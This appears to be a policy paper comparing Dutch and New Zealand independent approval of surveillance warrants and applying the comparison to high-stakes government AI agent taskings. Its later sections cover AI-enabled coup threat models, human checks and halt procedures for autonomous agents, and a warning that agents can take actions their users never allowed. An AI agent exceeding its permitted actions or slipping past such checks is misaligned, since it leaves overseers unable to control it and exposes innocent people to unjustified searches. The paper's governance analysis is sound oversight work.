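The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. To hack a computer or tap a phone, the AIVD needs permission from the interior minister and the MIVD from the defence minister. Since 2018, a board called the TIB has then checked whether the permission is lawful. Two of its three members have broad experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. If the board rules the permission unlawful, the service may not go ahead.

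"Unlawfully" sounds like a narrow test, but the TIB's report on 2025 lists five requirements. If the sanctions-busting exporters were a Dutch company whose shipments threatened national security, the board would ask:

- Necessity: does the AIVD need to use this power at all?
- Proportionality: would reading everyone's messages do harm out of proportion to the aim?
- Subsidiarity: is this the least intrusive power that could achieve the aim, or would secondary data do?
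- Targeting: could the AIVD limit the interception to, say, the shipping department?
- Formal requirements: if the AIVD used the same power against the company within the past year, does the request describe what that produced?

Dutch voters rejected the new surveillance law in a referendum in 2018. According to DutchNews.nl (2018), the government introduced it anyway but guaranteed that surveillance would be "as targeted as possible", a promise that privacy campaigners dismissed as worthless. In 2025 poor targeting was the board's second most common reason for rejecting a request, so the campaigners were probably too pessimistic.

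The board's report mentions no margin of judgment for the minister. A board that narrowly preferred secondary data would therefore reject the exporters' request, even if it thought the minister's view reasonable. But none of the five requirements is about whether an operation is good diplomacy or a sensible use of the AIVD's time. The board's role is close to the one Keir Starmer proposed for British commissioners in 2016.

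Permission usually lasts three months, and the board also reviews every renewal. Some operations have come up for renewal every three months for years, so the board can compare what a service promised with what it later found.

### How often the board says no

The board's rulings for most years since 2020 look like this:

| Period | Requests reviewed | Ruled unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2020 | 2,165 | 1.9% of the AIVD's, 8.1% of the MIVD's |
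| 2023 | 3,383 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 4,445 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 4,615 | 4.5% |

The rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2023, according to TIB (2024). In late 2018, during its first months, the board said that too many of the applications it had seen did not meet the letter of the law.

Proportionality is the most common reason for rejection. *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*, an article in the Dutch trade magazine Security Management, reports that most of the 159 rejections in 2024 involved an intrusion too large for its purpose. In 2025, proportionality was at least part of the reason for more than half of the 206 rejections.

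Some rejections in 2025 were for sloppiness, such as leaving out a required explanation or not mentioning that someone else also used the device. The board considered more than a quarter of the AIVD's rejections and about 15% of the MIVD's avoidable in this way. It thought this was partly because the AIVD had cut back its own legal checks. That fits Sir Adrian Fulford's view that checks inside British agencies and departments keep refusals low.

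In nearly 70% of the rejected cases, the service later submitted a revised request that the board approved. In the exporters' case, for example, the AIVD might use secondary data to identify four suspects and then ask to intercept only their messages. That left 60 requests in 2025, about one a week and 1.3% of the total, that the board did not approve in any form.

Some of these 60 concerned what the board calls non-targets, people or companies that are not a threat but may have information about someone who is. An innocent bookkeeper who handles the exporters' invoices is an example. The board sometimes allows surveillance of non-targets, but "certainly not" on the scale the services would like. A minister could reasonably want to read the bookkeeper's email because it might be the quickest way to get information about the exporters. That reason would be enough under *Wednesbury*, but the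 Dutch board has to decide for itself whether it justifies spying on someone nobody suspects.

### Disputes over hacking and cables

In one of its first big disputes, the board stopped a plan to hack an unnamed company and download information about millions of its clients. DutchNews.nl (2019) reports that the board found the plan disproportionate and thought the service had not properly justified it.

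In 2025, the MIVD wanted to hack a target without describing the specific technical risks. A hack might, for instance, crash a computer or leave it open to other intruders. The board knew of risks that the MIVD could have described, and it ruled the permission unlawful because neither the minister nor the board could judge proportionality without that description. Fulford would probably have sent the papers back to the minister, which would have had much the same effect. The case also shows the value of having an engineer on the board, since three judges might not have noticed that anything was missing.

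The longest-running disagreement is about tapping internet cables. The services collect large streams of data this way, mostly from people they are not investigating and never will. They had high expectations of it, but the board did not see those expectations met in the 2024 results. In 2025 the services tapped cables at more points and assigned more staff. In some investigations the results were somewhat comparable to those of a targeted hack, and in others there seemed to be none, even though the services were making progress with other methods. The board concluded that the amount of data was still out of proportion to the useful information it had produced, and it considers this when the services ask for renewals.

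The case for deferring to a minister about the value of intelligence is strongest before an operation starts. It weakens with every renewal, because the board can then look at what intelligence the cables have produced.

The public can follow these disputes only in outline. In its report on 2021, the TIB wanted to explain the scope and impact of certain powers, partly because the government was consulting on a bill to expand bulk interception. The two ministers considered the passages state secrets, so the board had to black them out.

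### The temporary law and the right to appeal

A temporary law that took effect on 1 July 2024 changed the board's role, mainly in investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes. It abolished the board's prior review for some powers. Another body, the CTIVD, can now give binding rulings on some of these points during and after an operation. The CTIVD already checked whether the services followed the rules when using their powers.

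The temporary law also loosened the rules on exploring cables, the stage at which the services take samples to find out which data streams are worth tapping. They no longer have to justify each channel they sample, and in 2025 they sampled more streams and more kinds of stream than before. But the law extended the board's work in one respect, by giving it a legal basis for reviewing the real-time collection of secondary data.

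Ministers can now appeal the board's rulings under this law to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The defence minister has done so once. In May 2025 the court found that the board had misunderstood both how far the minister's permission went and how the MIVD would reduce the data it collected. It annulled the ruling and told the board to make a new one.

An approver that decides proportionality afresh can exceed its role by judging a different operation from the one the minister approved, which is roughly what happened here. But this was a mistake about the facts, and a much more deferential approver could also have made it. The court did not hold that the board should defer to the minister.

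Because the minister can now appeal, the board has to cover every legal element when it rejects a request, including those nobody disputes. It used to write just enough to tell the service why it had rejected it. The extra work has delayed decisions in several operations and taken up much of a small staff's time. The right of appeal is also one-sided, because the target of an approved hack does not know there is anything to challenge. A short-staffed board might be tempted to approve a borderline request to avoid a court case.

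In one case the board helped a service keep an operation running. The service had asked to renew a years-old operation, this time under the temporary law, and the board expected to reject the request. An appeal might have left the operation suspended for months, so the board suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law, and approved that request at once. This was practical and hardly obstructive. But an approver who advises an applicant on how to succeed does some of the applicant's work, as American court staff sometimes do.

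The services made only 70 requests under the temporary law in 2025, or 1.5% of the total. The board rejected three, almost the same rate as under the ordinary law. That December the ministers sent parliament their first assessment, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025). The board thought it was too early to tell how the law was working.

A permanent replacement for the 2017 law is due in the summer of 2028. The government seems to have decided to combine prior review, later oversight and complaints in a single body, which both the TIB and the CTIVD wanted, but the body's design is not yet clear. When considering a new request, a single body could use what its inspectors had learned. But it would have to inspect operations its own members had approved, and might be reluctant to find fault with them.

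### Joint warrants in New Zealand

New Zealand also has two agencies. The NZSIS investigates threats such as terrorism and espionage, and the GCSB collects electronic intelligence. Under the Intelligence and Security Act 2017, both need a warrant for anything that would otherwise be unlawful, and nationality determines who issues it:

- Type 1 warrants cover New Zealand citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are, and classes of people that include any. The responsible minister and a Commissioner of Intelligence Warrants must issue them jointly.
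- Type 2 warrants cover everyone else, including foreigners who are in New Zealand. The minister issues them alone.

The three commissioners are all retired judges. *Taumaru* (Arnold and Mahuika, 2023), the first review that the Act required, explains that the minister and the commissioner must each be satisfied that a Type 1 warrant meets the legal tests and is appropriate. The activity must be necessary and proportionate, and the agency must have no reasonable, less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. A commissioner who thought secondary data would be enough to catch the exporters could not sign. Because the warrant must also be appropriate, a commissioner could probably refuse one that passed all the tests but seemed unwise. This arrangement is very close to the equal lock that British campaigners wanted.

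In practice, though, the minister and the commissioner work together. Under the Act, the commissioner must advise the minister on applications, and consider and deliberate on them with the minister. According to GCSB and NZSIS's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister 2026* (2026), the minister's office normally gets the papers at least two working days before a meeting. The commissioner has reviewed any Type 1 application by then, and also attends the meeting.

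This could work well for the exporters. In one meeting, the commissioner could ask about secondary data, the agency could answer, and the minister could agree to a narrower warrant. It also avoids Fulford's problem of a commissioner who knows something the minister doesn't.

The disadvantage is that two people who discuss a decision are less likely to catch each other's mistakes than two who make it separately. The commissioner's advisory role makes this worse, because it is awkward to advise a minister on how to approach an application and then block it. Arnold and Mahuika thought this kind of collaboration would be inappropriate for serving judges. To use them, New Zealand would have to separate the roles, so that the minister approved an application to the court and a judge decided on it.

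The choice of minister was also controversial. An earlier review had recommended that the Attorney-General issue the warrants, but Parliament gave the job to the minister in charge of the agencies. David Cunliffe, an opposition MP, accepted this but warned that such a minister might get too close to the agencies to see when other lawful means would prevent the harm. If he was right, the commissioner's independence is most valuable in judging whether those other means would be enough.

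### What the first review recommended

Arnold and Mahuika wanted to abolish the two types and have a minister and a commissioner issue every intelligence warrant jointly. They thought the distinction had lost its meaning, partly because of a legal dispute. Suppose the GCSB wants to intercept the messages of a foreign buyer in Dubai who regularly writes to exporters in Auckland. The Solicitor-General thought a Type 2 warrant was enough unless the GCSB intended to collect the New Zealanders' messages. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the agencies, thought a Type 1 warrant was needed if the GCSB could reasonably expect to collect them.

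The agencies commonly avoid the question by applying for both types of warrant together. A commissioner therefore already reviews much of their foreign work, though this duplicates some paperwork. Both agencies told the review that they supported removing the distinction. They would hardly have done so if joint warrants had been seriously hindering their work, although supporting the change is not quite the same as asking for a judge on every warrant.

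The review also recommended changes that would help a commissioner disagree with an agency. Applications should set out the arguments against the warrant as well as those for it. The Act should state the agencies' duty to be candid. Commissioners should also have access to independent technical experts, because they can currently get technical information only from the agencies.

More expertise will not solve every problem. People familiar with the process told the review that it is hard to judge whether a large dataset is necessary when the purpose is to find unknown suspects. The agency can learn whether the data is useful only by searching it, so an approver who decides the matter afresh is guessing, much like the minister. Dutch experience with cables suggests that approving such work for a short period, and requiring results before renewing it, would partly address this.

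None of this has become law. In June 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was still leading work on the government's response, more than three years after the review.

### Where New Zealand's disagreements come to light

According to NZSIS's *Our annual reports*, the minister and commissioners approved all 16 of its applications for Type 1 warrants in the year to June 2025, and the minister approved its one Type 2 application. The GCSB received 12 Type 1 and 10 Type 2 warrants that year, and none of its applications were declined.

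It is hard to tell from these figures whether ministers and commissioners agree, because a warrant still counts as approved if a commissioner objects at the meeting and the agency narrows its request. New Zealand does not publish anything like the Dutch count of requests that failed at first and passed later.

The best public evidence of disagreement comes from the Inspector-General, who reviews every warrant after it has been issued. MPs called the system a "triple lock" because of this third check, but an irregularity that the Inspector-General finds does not invalidate the warrant.

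IGIS (2024), a public report by Inspector-General Brendan Horsley, examined three counter-terrorism warrants from 2022 and 2023 that let the NZSIS target classes of people. Horsley found that the first two did not meet the legal tests for necessity and proportionality. The classes were too broad, and deciding who belonged to them was too subjective to justify approving the most intrusive powers in advance.

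Andrew Hampton, the head of the NZSIS, replied that the law allowed class warrants and that he had legal advice supporting his agency's use of them. According to the NZ Herald, he also said the agency had changed its paperwork and that the newest class warrants, which needed approval from the minister and the Chief Commissioner, took Horsley's concerns into account.

The earlier classes probably also included New Zealanders. If so, a minister and a retired judge had each been satisfied that the warrants were necessary and proportionate, but Horsley applied the same tests and disagreed. A demanding standard does not guarantee careful decisions, and a later inspection may find what two approvers missed.

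Class warrants also change what the approver decides. In the past the NZSIS often sought warrants for individuals and explained why it was investigating each one. The IGIS pointed out in a later annual report that an application for a class warrant cannot set out the case against a particular person. The commissioner approves a description of the class, and the agency then decides who fits it. Officials in Britain have similar discretion when they add datasets to an approved category.

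### How much full review slows the agencies down

The Dutch board handles nearly 100 requests a week and deals with about 96% of them within a week of the minister's permission. TIB (2025) reported no delays in 2024, when the number of requests rose by more than 30%. The board had 17 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million that year, or about €470 per request.

When a week is too long to wait, for example because a suspect is about to board a plane, the minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once. The service must then put the request in writing without delay so that the board can review it. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the service has to destroy what it collected. The services used this urgent procedure for 5.7% of requests in 2023 and 2.9% in 2025. If ordinary review had been hindering their work, that share would probably have risen.

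The board's budget leaves out the time that the services spend on applications, which may be the larger burden. In New Zealand, NZSIS applications averaged 33 pages in the second half of 2018, according to Scoop (2018). But much of that work would be necessary under any standard of review, since a minister also needs to know what they are approving. Canada's commissioner applies a more deferential standard and also expects detailed explanations.

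Two better arguments support the view that full review gets in the way. First, the Dutch parliament removed some prior review in 2024, which suggests it thought the board was too slow or too strict for certain cyber operations. Second, agencies may respond to demanding review by making fewer, broader requests. The published evidence does not show that this is why the NZSIS turned to class warrants, but having to write a 33-page application for each suspect would be a strong incentive. If agencies do respond this way, full review would take up little of their time because they would be avoiding much of it.

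### Why refusals stay uncommon

Refusals are uncommon in both countries. The Dutch board rejects about one request in 22 and later approves most of the rejected requests. New Zealand's agencies had no applications declined in the latest year with published figures, but there were only 39 warrants that year, and even the Dutch rate would have produced only one or two refusals.

The Dutch rejection rate seems well above the British one, but some of the difference may come from how each country counts. If a British commissioner asks for more information and the agency improves its application, the result counts as an approval. The Dutch board asks questions too, but when it rejects a request and later approves a revised version, the rejection stays in its figures.

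A stricter standard probably explains some of the rest, but the Dutch board still agreed with the minister more than 95% of the time. Ministers and services know what the board will accept, and most requests are probably easy to decide. The standard matters in cases like the exporters' warrant, on which sensible people disagree. The Dutch figures suggest that such cases are at most a few per cent of the total.

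## Which standard suits high-stakes AI tasking

No legislature set up these approvers to decide on AI taskings, though some already see parts of such taskings. Since 2025, several researchers and politicians have proposed that someone approve the government's riskiest uses of AI in advance. They discuss at length who that should be but say very little about how closely the approver should review the decision.

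### Proposals since 2025

Governments have always depended on people to carry out their orders. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) points out that soldiers and civil servants have strong reasons to resist abuses, since they have consciences and could go to prison. An AI system built to obey would not refuse for either reason, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole department.

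O'Keefe wants Congress to ban certain government uses of AI, such as in criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless Congress has passed a law approving the particular system. His example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. A malicious government could use it against opponents and leave allies alone.

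The proposal includes no standard of review and hardly needs one, because members of Congress can vote against a bill for any reason, which amounts to full merits review. O'Keefe even wants them to consider whether a system has good "character", as senators do with nominees for high office.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize power, comes closest to proposing a judicial approver. It suggests that several people should have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. It doesn't specify how closely the court should review those orders. Limiting the veto to unlawful orders doesn't settle this, because a review of lawfulness can include deciding proportionality afresh, as it does for the Dutch board.

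*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed building part of the check into AI agents themselves by designing them to refuse illegal orders. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argued that a government should verify that agents refuse illegal orders before it entrusts them with any power.

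The later *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why the checks should come before the agent acts. Lawsuits and prosecutions deter governments only weakly, partly because of immunities and pardons, and the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. The report includes independent veto points among the existing ways to prevent lawless government action, but does not specify what standard the veto holder should apply.

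The question of deference would remain even if AI agents were designed to follow the law. In Britain a disproportionate interference with privacy is unlawful, so such an agent would have to work out whether the orders it received were proportionate. Its designers would have to decide how much weight it should give the minister's opinion on that.

Other American proposals leave approval to the executive or ask only for information. According to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), the law professor Ashley Deeks suggests that Congress could require the president to approve high-risk uses of national security AI. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* names the law on covert action as a possible model. The president would then make the initial decision, and still no outside approver would apply a standard of review.

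Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require a very senior defence official to confirm in writing that the department had completed certain steps before using a high-consequence system. These steps include realistic testing, a legal review and procedures for switching the system off. The bill lists steps to complete but sets no standard of review, and the official works for the department that wants to use the system. Congress would have to approve some autonomous weapons by name, and could refuse for any reason. Another Senate bill, summarised by PolicyRisk, would require only a report listing the AI systems that have access to FISA data.

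By contrast, President Trump told military and intelligence agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster, in a memorandum that replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Agents that search 40,000 people's messages

Suppose the exporters turn out to belong to a large network that breaks sanctions. A British agency has lawfully intercepted the messages of 40,000 people who work for freight companies, and about 40 of them belong to the network. The agency wants AI agents to search the messages for three months. Officials would choose the first searches. An agent that found something suspicious could then open new searches itself, for example on everyone a suspect writes to, and look those people up in the agency's travel records.

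This case and the law behind it are hypothetical. The law requires a minister to authorise the tasking and an independent approver to approve it. The minister argues that shipments are leaving every week, and that waiting for a person to check each new search would slow the agents too much. The approver thinks analysts could check the new searches in a batch each morning and still catch the smugglers, but accepts that a sensible person could disagree.

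The new searches matter because they multiply mistakes. Suppose the first searches find 36 of the 40 smugglers and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, about 400 people. If the agents then search ten different contacts of each person they flagged, they will open about 4,360 new searches, roughly 4,000 of them on contacts of people flagged by mistake. An analyst who reads the batch each morning could throw out many of those before they run.

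What the approver can refuse depends on the standard and on what is wrong with the tasking:

| Problem with the tasking | Wednesbury | Reasonableness with reasons | Close proportionality review | Full merits review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law does not allow the agency to search these messages for this purpose | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The application gives two conflicting accounts of how analysts will supervise the agents, and the minister has not noticed | Probably approve | Refuse until the minister explains | Find out which account is true, then decide | Find out which account is true, then decide |
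| Morning batches would probably be enough, though a sensible minister could disagree | Approve | Approve if the minister has explained why not | Refuse the searches that agents open themselves | Refuse the searches that agents open themselves |
| The tasking is proportionate, but the approver would rather spend the money on customs officers | Approve | Approve if the minister has given coherent reasons | Approve | May refuse |

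The conflicting accounts might be a promise that an analyst will supervise every search, followed twenty pages later by a plan to run the agents overnight, when no analyst is at work. An approver applying the *Wednesbury* standard can accept this conflict if a reasonable minister could have chosen either arrangement. An approver who requires coherent reasons, as Canada's commissioner does under *Vavilov*, cannot accept it without a good explanation. Once the minister gives one, that approver has to accept the overnight searches, even if they still think running the searches in morning batches would be better.

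An approver who judges proportionality closely can accept the agency's claim that batches would delay the average search by half a day, and still refuse the tasking because they judge that sparing thousands of innocent people justifies the delay. Full merits review leads to the same refusal here. It gives the approver extra power only over the last problem in the table, where the approver's sole objection is that they would have spent the money differently.

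Whatever the standard, the approver needs the power to approve part of a tasking, as Canadian commissioners can for foreign intelligence. Without that power, the approver of the freight tasking would have to either allow 4,000 mistaken searches or reject the whole tasking.

### Whether the minister knows more than the approver

Expertise is one of the two main grounds for deferring to ministers, so an approver should defer on a question only if the minister or the officials advising them can answer it better than the approver can. No court has applied this test to an AI tasking, so the answers here are inferred from the surveillance cases and from what is known about AI agents.

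#### Legal authority

A judge knows more than a minister about whether the law allows a tasking, so has no reason to defer on that question. The hardest legal question may be how to classify what the machine does. America's surveillance court has already had to decide when a machine is searching people's messages rather than only sorting them, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review.

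Before analysts search messages collected under section 702, they must have a foreign intelligence purpose and record facts that justify the search. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) rewrote its rules so that machines could label and organise the messages without meeting these requirements. The court allowed this because an analyst still had to justify a search before seeing anything. In 2024 the court also allowed a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive but returns nothing until an analyst enters a query.

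In the court's view, the ordinary rules on searches apply when a machine retrieves messages for people to inspect or uses them itself. The court gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without human involvement. The rules apply in that case because the algorithm harms the person even though nobody has read their messages.

A British approver who borrowed this approach would treat every search a freight agent opens as a real search that needs its own justification in advance. The article argues that current AI probably cannot justify a search this way, because it would have to look at the protected messages first. That seems too strong for follow-up searches. An agent that finds a suspicious message in an approved search can cite it to justify the next one, as a human analyst would. The bigger problem is that agents could write 4,000 plausible reasons overnight,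 and nobody would have time to read them.

What an agency calls a tool can also affect whether anyone counts the searches made with it. In March 2026 the same court objected to tools that agencies had built for analysts to process raw messages, according to The American Prospect (2026), citing The New York Times. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that the published counts of searches for Americans in 2025 are therefore incomplete and that any abuses are probably going undetected. An approver should find out what a tool does before accepting that it only "processes" or "filters" data.

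#### The policy aim

The minister knows more than the approver about how much the sanctions matter, what the shipments could do in the wrong hands, and what else the agency could be working on. The minister also answers to Parliament for these priorities. An approver should therefore accept the minister's view of how important the aim is unless that view has no rational basis.

This deference should not extend to the choice of whom the agents search. O'Keefe's malicious government could give a respectable aim, such as stopping smuggling, and then choose freight companies whose owners support the opposition. The approver should ask how the agency chose its 40,000 people and whether the same method would also have selected a company owned by the minister's friends.

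#### Behaviour and error rate

A minister usually has no special knowledge of how an AI agent behaves. Deeks calls national security AI a "double black box" because secrecy hides the operation from outsiders and the people in charge may not fully understand the tool either. If a minister cannot explain why an agent opens one search rather than another, the approver has no ministerial expertise to defer to on that point.

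Independent experts can test the engineers' claims, but this is harder for agents than for software that only sorts messages. Testing a sorting tool on old messages can show how often it flags the wrong person, but an agent's behaviour over three months also depends on what it comes across. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August that agents can do things their users never intended or allowed, and that the risk grows with their autonomy, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

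The approver could therefore start with a trial. The agents might search 1,000 people's messages for a week and list the new searches they would open, without running any of them. If analysts found no good reason for 90 of every 100 proposed searches, the approver would know more than the minister did when authorising the tasking, and could send the minister the results.

A good test result could soon be out of date, because the agency might replace the agents' underlying model a month later. O'Keefe suggests that Congress list in advance which changes an approved system may undergo, so that staff can fix a security hole without asking again but cannot put the system to a riskier use. An approver could set a similar list and require a new test whenever a new model might search differently.

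#### Less intrusive means

The agency can better estimate how long morning checks would take, but the approver can judge just as well whether the delay is acceptable. The agency and the approver may also disagree about how much privacy people lose when only a machine reads their messages. The American court thought this much less intrusive than human review. It even saw some benefit to privacy, because the NSA's system produced smaller sets of data that were less likely to include Americans.

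Computer Weekly reports that Marion Oswald, who helped develop the framework that IPCO's panel built on, thinks collecting people's data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody sees it. She and her co-authors found that only one in ten people supported national security agencies' use of predictive tools.

These views are easier to reconcile than they look. The freight workers lost some privacy when the agency intercepted their messages, and an agent that sorts the messages by language adds little to that loss. A lorry driver among them loses much more when an agent picks him out, reads a year of his messages and adds his travel records. The minister has no special insight into how much this matters to the driver.

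The approver should also consider arrangements between full autonomy and a check on every search. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that government agents now act too quickly and too often for any official to review each action, and proposes sending some of an agent's actions to a named officer before the agent takes them. In the freight case, the agents could open searches on people who had written directly to a known smuggler, but would need an analyst's permission to search anyone else, and to search any lawyer or journalist, even one who had written to the smuggler.

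#### The ability to stop

The approver can test this by asking for a demonstration. If the department says staff can halt the agents at any time, the approver's expert can ask for a halt during the trial and time it. Gillibrand's bill would require the people responsible for a high-consequence system to have both the authority and the "practical ability" to pause it.

That ability is of little use if nobody is watching. Suppose the agents can open 200 searches an hour, and the analysts are away from six in the evening until nine the next morning. If something goes wrong just after the analysts leave, the agents could open 3,000 bad searches before anyone notices. A limit of 300 new searches between human checks would prevent most of the damage. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel similarly asks in its aid whether human judgement is involved before one AI tool triggers further data collection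 or another tool.

Stopping the agents also does not undo what they have done, so the applicant should explain in the application what will happen to the files on people the agents searched by mistake, including any copies in other databases.

If these answers are right, the minister has a clear advantage only in judging how important the aim is. Close proportionality review therefore seems best for the tasking as a whole, provided the approver defers to the minister on that one question and the minister must give written reasons. This division between close review and deference resembles the one that would improve the American surveillance test.

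### What mistakes cost

A stricter approver stops more bad taskings but also refuses more good ones. The following figures are made up to illustrate this.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications are unjustified and the other 950 are sound. Under light review, the approver stops 10 of the unjustified applications and wrongly refuses about 5 of the sound ones (0.5%). Under full review, the approver forms an independent view, stops 30 unjustified applications and wrongly refuses about 48 sound ones (5%).

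Full review therefore stops 20 more unjustified taskings and wrongly refuses about 43 more sound ones. Dividing the second number by the first shows that full review is better if a wrongful approval is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and light review is better if the ratio is lower. For example, if a wrongful approval is three times as bad, stopping 20 of them is worth 60 wrongful refusals, more than the 43 or so that full review adds.

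The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the other percentages the same.

| Assumption | Extra unjustified taskings that full review stops | Extra sound taskings that it refuses | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 | 43 | 2.1 |
| Only 10 in 1,000 applications are unjustified | 4 | 45 | 11 |
| 200 in 1,000 are unjustified | 80 | 36 | 0.45 |
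| Full review stops only 20 of the 50 unjustified ones | 10 | 43 | 4.3 |
| Full review wrongly refuses 2% of sound ones, not 5% | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |

The share of unjustified applications makes the biggest difference in the table. If an agency's own lawyers remove nearly all the unjustified ones first, as Fulford believed British lawyers did, most of the applications a strict approver refuses will be justified. Nobody knows what the share would be for AI taskings. It would probably be higher than for ordinary warrants at first, because agencies have decades of practice at writing warrant applications and much less at describing what an AI agent might do.

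The original figures are also quite harsh on full review, because under them the approver wrongly refuses 48 in every 1,000 applications. The Dutch board rejected about 45 in every 1,000 during 2025, and even the services would presumably admit that some of those rejections were right. A new approver without the board's experience might do worse.

The harm from each mistake depends on the tasking. If the approver wrongly refuses the freight agents' power to open searches, the agency can usually narrow its request and apply again, as the Dutch services do, so the harm is a delay and perhaps a missed shipment. If the approver wrongly grants the power, thousands of people have their messages searched for no good reason, and nobody can reverse that. A ratio above 2.1 seems reasonable here.

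If the agents are looking for a bomb that may go off tomorrow, a wrongful refusal could be far worse than any number of mistaken searches, so a strict approver needs an urgent procedure. The British version allows three working days, which would be too long for agents. At 200 searches an hour, the freight agents could start 14,400 searches in 72 hours. An urgent approval could let the agents start the searches officials had chosen at once, while setting a low limit on any others until the approver had read the file.

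In this illustration, "full review" covers both close proportionality review and full merits review. Moving from proportionality review to merits review would probably make the figures worse, because the approver would catch few extra disproportionate taskings but would refuse some proportionate ones for reasons of money or diplomacy, which the minister is better placed to judge.

### Skill, blame and authorship

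Judges' limited understanding of AI is no reason to defer to a minister who does not understand the system either. Many people doubt that judges understand enough about AI to review decisions about its use, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) observes that courts already struggle to review the substance of expert agencies' decisions because they may lack the context to understand them.

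A better solution is to give approvers their own experts. IPCO can already call on six, including academics and former spies, according to Computer Weekly. The Dutch board has a technical expert as a full member. The experts should not work for the department. O'Keefe makes the same point about Congress, which he thinks should have its own AI office rather than depend on executive bodies for information.

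An expert could also draw 100 at random from the thousands of reasons that agents write for their own searches, and check whether the messages support them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests this kind of sampling for AI systems that explain an agency's proposals to the public. If 30 of the 100 reasons were nonsense, the approver would have good grounds to withdraw the agents' power to open searches.

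Expertise is of limited use if the agency misleads the approver. IPCO has investigated how the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal came to receive false evidence concerning someone known as Agent X. Both have experienced judges, and the tribunal specialises in this field. An approver's experts should therefore be able to run the AI agents and read their logs themselves, because even a well-written description of a system may be wrong.

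Assigning blame is a harder problem. If the agents flag an innocent lorry driver and the police arrest him at a port, the minister can say that a judge approved the tasking, the judge can say that the minister made the decision, and both can blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that an agent's output may not legally be a decision if no authorised official adopted it.

Forsyth wanted to keep the minister's role distinct from the judge's, partly for this reason. Close proportionality review can keep the roles distinct if each person signs for different things. The minister would be responsible for the aim and for choosing to use agents, and the approver for finding that the intrusion is justified. A named official would be responsible for running the agents. Heavy deference may blur responsibility more than close review does, because the minister can sign quickly, trusting a judge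 to catch any mistakes, while the judge assumes the minister has thought carefully.

This doesn't protect an approver who refuses a tasking shortly before an attack, but publishing the approver's written reasons later, with the secrets removed, would at least let people see whether the refusal was sensible at the time.

An approver who takes a close interest in the details may also start to design the tasking. The approver of the freight tasking might propose the morning batches, choose the limit of 300 searches and recommend a different model. Having helped design the tasking, the approver may be slow to notice or admit that it doesn't work. The minister would then answer to Parliament for a plan that somebody else wrote.

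A workable rule might be that an approver can narrow a tasking but not add to it. The approver could cut the number of people, shorten the period or remove the agents' power to open searches, because the minister has already authorised everything that remains. Telling the agency to use a different model or search another database would create a tasking that no minister had considered. The approver could still explain what is wrong and let the department find a solution, even if the department then proposes the one the approver had in mind.

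Removing part of a tasking can also change it more than the approver realises. Without the power to open new searches, the agents might find so few smugglers that the minister would no longer think it worth searching 40,000 people's messages. The approver should return the narrower version to the minister, in line with Fulford's rule, and the agents should not start until the minister confirms that it is still worth doing.
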